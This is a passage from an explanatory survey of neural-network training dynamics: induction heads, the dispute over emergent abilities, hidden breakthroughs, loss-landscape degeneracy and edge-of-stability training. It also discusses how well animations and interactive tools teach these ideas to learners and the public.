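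Olsson and colleagues did not remove heads from their largest models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, and had only 14 or 15 checkpoints of each. For those models, the evidence is mainly that the same changes happened together. They acknowledge that other circuits combining several heads could form at the same time and contribute to in-context learning. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) noted that researchers still knew relatively little about how induction heads emerge.

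### Jumps that come from the vertical axis

Another common curve plots ability against model size, so each point is a different finished model. On some tasks, small models do no better than chance, but above a certain size, models suddenly do well. Researchers called these abilities "emergent" and worried that a dangerous one might also appear without warning.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the choice of score can produce a sudden jump. Many tests count an answer as right only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, a ten-token answer is right with probability p¹⁰.

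| Accuracy per token | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

The chance of a perfect answer rises sharply only late in training, even though the model has been making fewer mistakes throughout. A small test exaggerates this jump, because a model that answers one in a thousand questions correctly will probably score zero on a test of 100.

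Schaeffer's team tested this on four models of the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy jumped with model size when the answer had four or five digits. When the researchers scored the same answers by the number of changes needed to correct them, performance improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest model's accuracy was above chance.

They also examined abilities that another researcher had labelled emergent in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests. More than 92 percent appeared under two scores, one requiring an exact match and the other giving either full or no credit on a multiple-choice question. They also created apparent jumps on purpose. The accuracy of a family of image classifiers rose smoothly with size, but performance seemed to jump when they gave credit only for classifying several images in a row correctly.

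A jump in such a plot is therefore weak evidence of a jump in the model. Some jumps may still come from the model rather than the score, and Schaeffer and colleagues state that language models may have emergent abilities. In an interview with Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, Schaeffer made the stronger claim that the mirage of emergent abilities exists only because of the choice of metric.

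Later work found jumps that remained when the score was changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compares checkpoints by their training loss instead of their size. On multiple-choice exams, accuracy improved markedly only once the loss fell below a certain value. The probability given to the right answer and the Brier score, which adds up squared errors in the probabilities, showed the same pattern, although neither is all-or-nothing. Developers can watch the loss approach a known threshold, so a bend there is less alarming than an unpredictable jump.

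*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes during training in several continuous measures at once, including word length and vocabulary use. One badly chosen score is unlikely to explain all of these changes, but the paper tracks small models over time, while the original dispute was about model size.

There are also objections to the 2023 analysis. Schaeffer's team searched BIG-Bench for jumps using a formula that roughly divides the total improvement by the typical improvement from one model to the next. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example of four models scoring 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent. The total improvement is 85 points and the median step is 10, so the result is 8.5, which is below the threshold for emergence even though the last step looks like a jump.

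Part of the disagreement is about what the score is for. Someone who needs a correct sum gains little from a model that gets eight digits out of ten right, so for that person the jump is real. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) makes a similar point, that a score also has to reflect whether the model has mastered the task. For forecasting, a smooth score is more useful because it shows progress before the jump. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a jump still appears with a different score, different test examples or a different prompt, and whether a mechanism inside the model explains it. There is good evidence of such a mechanism for the induction-head bump, at least in small models.

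### Jumps that an average hides

A smooth curve can be misleading too. Suppose a model learns 100 skills, each within a few steps, at times spread evenly over training. If each skill lowers the average loss by 0.01, the loss curve falls in a nearly straight line with no visible jumps.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for such jumps by following each example's loss separately and dividing each change in it among different directions in parameter space. For each direction, they multiplied the distance the parameters had moved by the slope of the example's loss in that direction, with a correction for curvature. If one direction lowers the loss by 0.3 while another raises it by 0.2, the example's loss curve shows only a fall of 0.1.

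The directions were the Hessian eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, collected from many checkpoints. The researchers discarded directions along which the average loss did not fall, since these probably reflected oscillation. For each remaining direction, a computer grouped the examples whose losses changed in similar ways at similar times.

The method was tested on a transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Some digits of the answer require carrying a 1 from the previous column, and the aim was to see whether any group would separate these digits from the rest.

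| What the grouping used | Largest share of carries in any group | Groups with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on each example | 51.4 percent | 0 percent |
| Loss split by individual weight | 79.2 percent | 1.9 percent |
| Loss split by Hessian direction | 97.3 percent | 35.5 percent |

The examples that needed carrying improved together, but only along certain directions. The first column of figures somewhat favours the new method, which makes a separate set of groups for every direction and so has more chances to produce a good one. The last column is weaker evidence, because every curve has a sharpest turn somewhere, even if it is gentle, and a "hidden breakthrough" means only that this turn came after step 1,000, when the ordinary loss had flattened out.

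The team also trained a 40-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and found patterns, most of which an average loss curve would have hidden. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One group consisted of places where the next word was "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, the loss fell for phrases that rename a noun and rose for similar-looking items in lists, and the two curves were near mirror images.

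The groups show which examples improved together, but they don't show that a direction is responsible for a skill. One could test this by undoing the movement along the direction and checking whether the model loses the skill. The method needs frequent checkpoints and many Hessian calculations, and Kangaslahti and colleagues have used it only on small models.

### Stages in the shape of the loss

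Another approach measures how freely the weights can change without raising the loss, rather than tracking individual skills. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a quantity called the local learning coefficient, λ. Around a minimum of the loss, the volume of parameter settings whose loss is at most ε higher is roughly proportional to ε to the power λ when ε is small. A low λ means that this volume shrinks slowly as ε shrinks, because many changes to the weights have little effect on the loss. The loss is then said to be more degenerate.

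With a single weight w and a minimum at w = 0, one can work out λ by hand.

| Loss | Settings with a loss of at most ε | λ | If ε becomes 10,000 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | from −ε^(1/2) to ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | the range becomes 100 times smaller |
| w⁴ | from −ε^(1/4) to ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | the range becomes 10 times smaller |
| does not depend on w | all | 0 | the range does not change |

λ differs from the curvature in a surface plot. The loss 100w² is much steeper than w², but λ is 1/2 for both. The Hessian at the minimum is zero for both w⁴ and the unused weight, but their λ values differ. In the two-weight model with loss (1 − w₁w₂)², λ is 1/2 at every minimum, although some minima are far sharper than others.

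Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a transformer, so the researchers estimated it. They made many small random changes to a checkpoint's weights, steered towards low loss, and measured how much the loss rose on average. They then plotted the estimate over training and marked a new stage wherever the smoothed curve levelled off. This method gave five stages for a language model with two attention layers and about 3 million parameters.

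| Training steps | What changed in the model |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | It learned which token usually follows the current one |
| 900 to 6,500 | It learned common phrases of three or four tokens and began to use word order |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Heads that look at the previous token formed |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads formed, and the model began to benefit from earlier text |
| after 17,000 | The researchers found no significant change |

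Most of these boundaries barely show in the loss curve. The estimate of λ is useful because it can point to a change before anyone knows what to look for, whereas the measures that tracked grokking required knowing the finished network's five frequencies.

A second transformer, trained to predict numbers from examples in its input, also went through five stages. λ fell in two of them. The model kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones, and many weights in its normalization layers shrank to zero. Statistics based on the Hessian did not show clear boundaries between the stages.

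The title claims more than the experiments establish. Hoogland and colleagues leave it to future work to show that changes in degeneracy cause changes in the model, and they found no significant change in the last stage of either transformer. They also looked for changes that matched stages they had already marked, and a model changes in so many ways early in training that some matches are likely by chance. Other training runs gave similar stages, so the stages are less likely to be an accident of one run. Strictly, λ is defined only at a minimum, and most checkpoints are not at one.

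### Sharpness that climbs and then stops

A plot of the sharpness (the Hessian's largest eigenvalue) over training contradicts the common description of training as a ball that rolls down the side of a bowl and settles at the bottom.

The bowl picture comes with a limit on the step size. Take a parabola with curvature a:

L = ½·a·x²

The slope at x is ax, so one step of gradient descent with step size η (also called the learning rate) gives

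new x = x − η·a·x = (1 − ηa)·x

Each step therefore multiplies x by 1 − ηa. The ball approaches the bottom only if this factor is between −1 and 1, which means that a must be less than 2/η. With a step size of 0.1, the limit is 20. At a curvature of 19 the factor is −0.9, so x changes sign at every step and shrinks. At 21 it is −1.1, and after 50 steps x is about 117 times as far from the bottom as it was at the start. In a bowl with many dimensions, each Hessian eigenvector behaves like a separate parabola, so the sharpness must stay below 2/η. (The river-valley example L = 50x² − y was exactly at the limit. Its curvature across the valley was 100 and its step size 0.02, which is why x alternated between two values.)

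Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that training can succeed even when the sharpness reaches the limit and the loss rises at some steps. They used full-batch gradient descent, which computes each step from all the training examples, so random batches could not cause fluctuations. In a small network trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with a step size of 0.01, the sharpness rose until it reached 2/η, or 200. The weights then began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, further each time, as they would on a parabola, and about 215 steps later the loss spiked.

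The sharpness hovered at or just above 200, and the loss kept falling over the long run despite short-term swings, which would have grown without limit on a parabola. The same happened in a range of architectures, including a transformer trained on text.

Two experiments show that the step size determines where the sharpness levels off. When the researchers reduced the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 during training, the sharpness started rising again and stopped at the new limit of 300. Momentum changes the limit on a parabola to (2 + 2β)/η, where η is the step size and β is the strength of the momentum, and the sharpness levelled off at this limit when they trained with momentum.

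Keeping below the limit is possible but very slow. When a VGG network was trained on CIFAR-10 with tiny steps, its sharpness climbed from 6.3 to 2,227.6. To stay stable throughout, the step size would have to be below 0.0009, and training would take at least 16,622 steps. With a step size of 0.16, it took 329 steps. A spiky loss curve therefore does not by itself mean that something has gone wrong. The narrowness of the valley around a trained network can also reflect the step size its developers chose, which is another reason to be careful about judging networks by flatness.

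The sharpness does not always climb to the limit. It rises less in wide networks and on easy tasks, and with the usual classification loss it drops at the end of training. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) describes how large steps can lower the sharpness before it climbs back. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports that the sharpness climbs only if it starts below the level at which it would stabilize and the effective step size allows it to rise.

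### Why the swings stay bounded

A parabola has the same curvature everywhere, so it cannot explain why the swings stop growing. In a network, the curvature across a valley can change along it. With x and y again as the positions across and along the valley, let S(y) be the curvature across it at y. The part of the loss that comes from being off the valley floor is

½·S(y)·x²

and its slope along the valley is ½·S′(y)·x², where S′(y) is the rate at which the curvature changes. As x swings from side to side, its sign changes but x² remains positive. Every step therefore includes a push towards places where S is smaller, and larger swings push harder. Once the sharpness drops below 2/η, the swings shrink, the push weakens and the sharpness starts to rise again.

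Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, credit this argument to work that Damian and others published in 2023. Cohen and colleagues derived an equation for a smooth path, the central flow, that follows the average position of the swinging network rather than each swing. The loss along this path falls steadily. The loss that people plot is higher because the swings add to it, so it can rise temporarily while the average position is still improving.

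They tested the theory by comparing its predicted path with real training on several practical architectures. It accurately predicted the smoothed loss curves for both plain gradient descent and RMSProp, which adjusts the step size for each parameter. This is a much stricter test than drawing a valley that resembles training, because the predicted numbers could have been wrong. Unlike a loss curve, the equations also showed that adaptive methods such as RMSProp steer towards regions of lower curvature, where they can take larger steps.

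The derivation is informal, and the theory assumes that sharpness tends to rise without explaining why. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) analyse a narrower case more rigorously in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*. They constructed a simple function with the same behaviour and explained mathematically why training on it ends with a sharpness close to 2/η. *Edge Flow* (2026) argues that central flows have shortcomings and proposes another model, which also reproduces the individual loss spikes and the oscillation of the sharpness.

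Almost everyone trains networks on random batches of examples rather than on all the examples at once. In the 2021 experiments, the sharpness did not settle at a predictable level with random batches, though larger steps and smaller batches led to lower sharpness. Researchers are still studying how far any of this applies to training large language models, as in the recent paper *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026).

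## Animations and interactive demonstrations for learners and the public

Films and browser demonstrations show pictures of neural networks to people who will never do research on them. These viewers can rarely redraw a picture with other settings or compare it with a control, so what they learn depends heavily on what the picture's maker chose to show.

### A network that fits on the screen

TensorFlow Playground trains a small neural network in the browser while the user watches. *Direct-Manipulation Visualization of Deep Networks* (Smilkov, Carter and colleagues, 2017) describes how it works. The network's inputs are the coordinates, x₁ and x₂, of points on a square, and a typical task is to separate two groups of points. The user picks one of four data sets, from well-separated clusters to interleaved spirals, and sets the number of layers and neurons, the activation function, the step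 size and several other options. Lines between the neurons represent the weights, with colour showing each weight's sign and thickness showing its size.

Each neuron also has a heatmap of its activation at every point of the square. The network has only two inputs, so the heatmap leaves none out. For a network that takes 784-pixel images, a two-dimensional heatmap could show only a slice through the possible images. Rescaling a ReLU neuron changes the thickness of its lines but, as in Fleuret's slides, does not move the border of the area where it is active.

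Playground suits lessons about how neurons combine. Suppose one group of points lies inside a circle of radius 0.5 and the other group surrounds it. A single neuron that receives x₁ and x₂ can only divide the square with a straight line, so the network needs hidden neurons to build a closed boundary. But the user can also switch on the inputs x₁² and x₂², and then one neuron is enough, because

0.25 − x₁² − x₂²

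is positive inside the circle and negative outside it.

Users can also learn from failures. With the step size at its maximum, the lines grow thick, the heatmaps show harsh contrasts and the points remain mixed. In a network with more neurons than it needs, the heatmaps show that some neurons in the first layer already separate the groups almost perfectly. Users can predict what a change will do and test the prediction within seconds, which they can't do with a film.

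*Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (2018), a survey, describes the tool as a go-to for gaining intuition, and *GAN Lab* (2018) reports that Google built it into a machine-learning course for employees that later became public. Smilkov and colleagues saw onlookers laugh and even gasp as a network failed to separate the spirals. These reactions are evidence of engagement, but the researchers did not test what anyone had learned.

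It is also unclear how well intuitions from small networks carry over to large ones. *Visual Exploration of Gradient Descent (many images)* describes training many networks with fewer than 100 neurons to multiply complex numbers, and reports that it was hard to say whether the resulting intuitions apply to anything else.

### The ball on the hill

The standard public image of training is a ball rolling downhill. 3Blue1Brown's animated lesson *Gradient descent, how neural networks learn* recommends this image and draws the loss as a function of one or two inputs, although its example network has 13,002 parameters.

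Much of the image of training as moving downhill across a landscape is accurate. *The Loss Landscape*, a short essay, matches position with the parameters, altitude with the loss and slope with the gradient. The image explains why the starting point matters, why each step uses only the slope at the current position, and why a large step can overshoot the bottom.

Other parts of the rolling-ball picture are misleading. A real ball carries its speed forward, but each step of plain gradient descent depends only on the current slope. (Momentum adds something like speed.) Training on random batches also uses a slightly different loss at every step, as if the hill changed shape while the ball rolled. And a network may keep swinging across a valley at the edge of stability instead of coming to rest at the bottom.

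The most important false belief is that a valley is a trap. A ball in a hollow on a drawn surface has walls all round it, but in a space with many more directions, an apparent hollow may be a saddle point with a way down that the drawing omits. *The Loss Landscape* points out how badly everyday intuition fails in such spaces. The outer 1 percent of a solid ball's radius contains about 3 percent of its volume in three dimensions, but more than 99.99 percent in 1,000 dimensions.

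3Blue1Brown also describes the gradient without a landscape, as a list of small changes to make to the parameters. In the network with nine numbers, the gradient had an entry of 8 for the weight on neuron A and 2 for the final bias. A small change to that weight therefore affects the loss four times as much as the same change to the bias. This description works equally well for networks with billions of parameters, but it is harder to animate than a landscape.

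### A valley that opens beneath the ball

Welch Labs' *The Misconception that Almost Stopped AI [How Models Learn Part 1]* (2025), a popular film, is meant to correct the belief about traps. It plots the loss of a Llama language model with 1.2 billion parameters along random directions, then shows what training looks like on this surface. The network seems to drop through a "wormhole" into a valley that was not there before, instead of rolling down a slope.

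The loss function stays the same during training, but the plot shows only a slice of it. When training moves the network in directions that the plot leaves out, the slice changes. Li and colleagues found that random directions capture almost none of a training path, so in a plot that uses them, the ball hardly moves across the picture while the surface beneath it sinks.

The same thing happens in the two-weight model with loss (1 − w₁w₂)². Suppose an animation plots the loss against w₁ alone, from 0 to 2. While w₂ is 0.1, the curve slopes gently from 1 down to 0.64. Once training has raised w₂ to 1, the curve has a valley at w₁ = 1, where the loss is zero. The valley seems to form during training, although every pair of weights has the same loss as before.

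*Think about local minima in thousands of dimensions*, a viewer's post, quotes the film's main argument that training gets stuck for good only if it is stuck in every dimension at once, which becomes less likely as the number of parameters grows. If 20 directions were each independently as likely to curve up as down, all 20 would curve up about one time in a million.

In this argument, "every dimension" has to include combinations of parameters. At the saddle point of the two-weight model, for example, the loss falls only if both weights change together. The curvatures of a real network are also not independent coin tosses. In *Visualising how AI training avoids getting stuck in local minima*, an online discussion of the film, one commenter objected that extra dimensions also create more places where a minimum could be. Training can also fail without getting trapped, as it did for the 156-layer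 network without skip connections. A viewer who concludes that large networks cannot get stuck is overstating the case, as is one who believes that training usually gets trapped.

Some viewers took away the main point. DeLong (2025), in *The Best Things I Have Found on the Unreasonable Effectiveness*, concluded that the downhill picture is misleading for huge models and that the wormhole comes from our low-dimensional view. In the online discussion, a viewer with a master's degree in the field said the film improved their understanding. Another complained that only five seconds of the film answer the question, and that it should have compared minima in one and two dimensions to show how saddle points arise. These viewers chose to write about the film, so their impressions cannot show what a typical viewer learned.

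### Choosing an attractive view

Other films move across loss surfaces as if over mountain ranges. In their textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) recommend two of these films because they think such images make the subject easier to follow. They also warn that someone can try random directions until a view looks appealing and then show only that view.

Finding a striking slice of a loss landscape takes little effort. If one slice in 20 has some striking feature, a person who tries 50 has a 92 percent chance of finding at least one. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* notes that the number of possible pairs of directions is enormous and that the centre point can also be chosen freely. It shows nine random pairs for each kind of loss, which at least lets readers see how much the view varies. A film usually follows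 one surface, and viewers cannot tell how many others its maker rejected.

An artist may reasonably choose the most beautiful view of a loss surface. Li and colleagues' project page links to a site of "stunning artistic renderings", which clearly presents the images as art. Such an image becomes misleading when someone reuses it as evidence of what a typical loss surface looks like.

### Edges that the network did not learn

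3Blue1Brown's series *Neural Networks* began in October 2017 with *But what is a Neural Network?*, which introduces a network that recognizes handwritten digits, with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 16 neurons and ten outputs. The lesson suggests that the first hidden layer might detect short edges and the second might combine them into loops and lines, but it presents this as a hope to be checked later. An edge detector would have a strip of positive weights with negative weights around it, so a thin line would activate it more strongly than a large bright blob.

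3Blue1Brown's *Analyzing our neural network* examines a trained network that classifies about 96 percent of new images correctly. Its first-layer weights nevertheless look "almost random", with a few loose blobs and no clear edges. When the input is random noise, the network confidently classifies it as the digit 5.

Architecture and training data help explain why AlexNet's first layer learned edges and that of the lesson's network did not. A convolutional filter covers only neighbouring pixels, whereas each first-layer neuron in the lesson's network has a weight for every pixel and no built-in information about which pixels are next to each other. The lesson's training images are also all small, centred digits.

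Some of the weights may look random because training never changed them. The gradient for a first-layer weight is proportional to the brightness of its pixel. If a pixel near the border is black in every training image, plain gradient descent leaves its weights at their random starting values. Drawing the same weights before training would show which parts of the pattern the network had learned.

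Someone who watches only the first lesson could easily remember the edges and loops but forget that they were a guess. The full series is more useful because viewers see this plausible explanation fail when its author looks at the weights.

### What ratings measure

Sharma and Rawassizadeh (2026) compared seven teaching tools, including their own, NeuroViz. It animates activations moving forward through a network, error signals moving back, and each weight changing when the signal reaches its neuron. The 31 participants were graduate students who already knew how neural networks work. They spent five to seven minutes with each tool and then filled in questionnaires.

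| Tool | Usability (0 to 100) | Workload (1 to 5, lower is better) | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroViz | 80.97 | 1.68 | 4.20 |
| TensorFlow Playground | 77.82 | 1.75 | 3.93 |
| LLM Visualization | 67.18 | 2.11 | 3.85 |
| Transformer Explainer | 66.85 | 2.15 | 3.89 |
| CNN Explainer | 65.48 | 2.27 | 3.94 |
| GAN Lab | 64.92 | 2.19 | 3.82 |
| Netron | 59.76 | 2.38 | 3.63 |

The difference in usability between NeuroViz and Playground was not statistically significant. When participants ranked five of the tools, Playground came first for clarity and trustworthiness, and NeuroViz for usefulness and overall performance.

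Ratings can reveal what a test of understanding would miss. For example, a student might pass the test but find the tool too tiring to use again. Some participants also said they found GAN Lab engaging but confusing, and one thought a newcomer to NeuroViz would not necessarily understand what was going on.

But ratings do not measure whether someone can predict what will happen when the step size doubles. Of the 26 participants who gave a clear answer, 19 reported that the tools had changed how transparent neural networks seemed to them. That change could come from real understanding or from watching a clear animation, and in the experiments on synthetic images, people's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. A study could separate the two by randomly assigning beginners to an interactive tool or to still pictures with the same information, then giving everyone new problems a week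 later. Sharma and Rawassizadeh leave learning outcomes to a future study.

### Animation against still pictures

Research on teaching other subjects gives some idea of how well animations might work. Tversky, Morrison and Betrancourt (2002), in *Animation*, reviewed experiments on how people learn about complex systems such as machines, circuits and computer programs. In many cases where animation seemed to teach better than still images, the comparison was unfair. For example, an animation of the heart showed the paths of the blood, which the still diagram left out. In other experiments, only the animation group could interact with the material or make predictions, and both are known to help learning on their own.

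The closest case to neural networks is an experiment in which college students learned computer algorithms. Watching an animation helped about as much as predicting the algorithm's next result from still pictures. In another experiment, people learned to use a computer program. Those who watched an animation finished the training faster than those who read text, but were slower on the test. A week later, the animation group's performance had declined, while the text group's had improved.

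Tversky and colleagues propose two conditions for a good animation. Its structure should match the idea it conveys, and viewers must be able to perceive and understand it. Training is a change over time, so an animation meets the first condition easily. The second is harder when dozens of weights and heatmaps change at once. Novices who watched animated weather maps focused on whatever stood out and missed the causes. Tversky and colleagues expect that letting learners stop, replay and slow down an animation would help.

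Later studies found a modest advantage for animation. *Instructional animation versus static pictures* (Höffler and Leutner, 2007) combined 26 studies and found an average gain of 0.37 standard deviations. *Does animation enhance learning?* (Berney and Bétrancourt, 2016) combined 61 studies with 7,036 participants and found a gain of 0.226 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the second gain would move an average learner from the 50th to about the 59th percentile.

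The gain from animation varies widely around the average. Berney and Bétrancourt found a gain of 0.336 when a spoken commentary accompanied the animation, and 0.883 when the lesson had no text. The gain was also clear, at 0.309, when the animation ran at its own pace, so learners can benefit without controlling it. Animation helps most when people have to learn exactly how something moves, and hardly at all when the motion is not part of the lesson. It should therefore be more useful for showing how a network swings across a valley during training than for showing how its layers are arranged.

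Studies of medical animations offer evidence about the general public. According to *How effective are video animations as information tools for patients*, 53 percent of comparisons on knowledge and 34 percent of those on attitudes significantly favoured animation. In nearly half of the knowledge comparisons, however, people received the animation on top of the usual information, so some of the benefit may come from the extra material.

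### Do scientific images persuade?

A picture might also make a claim more convincing without teaching anything. In 2008, the psychologists David McCabe and Alan Castel reported that students rated the reasoning in short articles about brain research slightly higher when the text came with a brain scan than when it came with a bar chart or no image. Some of the articles made bad arguments, such as that watching television improves mathematical ability because watching television and doing maths activate the same part of the brain.

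The result became well known but did not hold up well. Robert Michael and colleagues repeated the study in ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people. In 2013 they combined their results with the original data and reported that a brain image had little or no influence on whether readers agreed with an article.

These experiments used brain scans, so they are only indirect evidence about pictures of loss surfaces or neurons. They also measured agreement with a written claim, not viewers' confidence in their own reading of a picture, so they don't show whether pictures make viewers overconfident.
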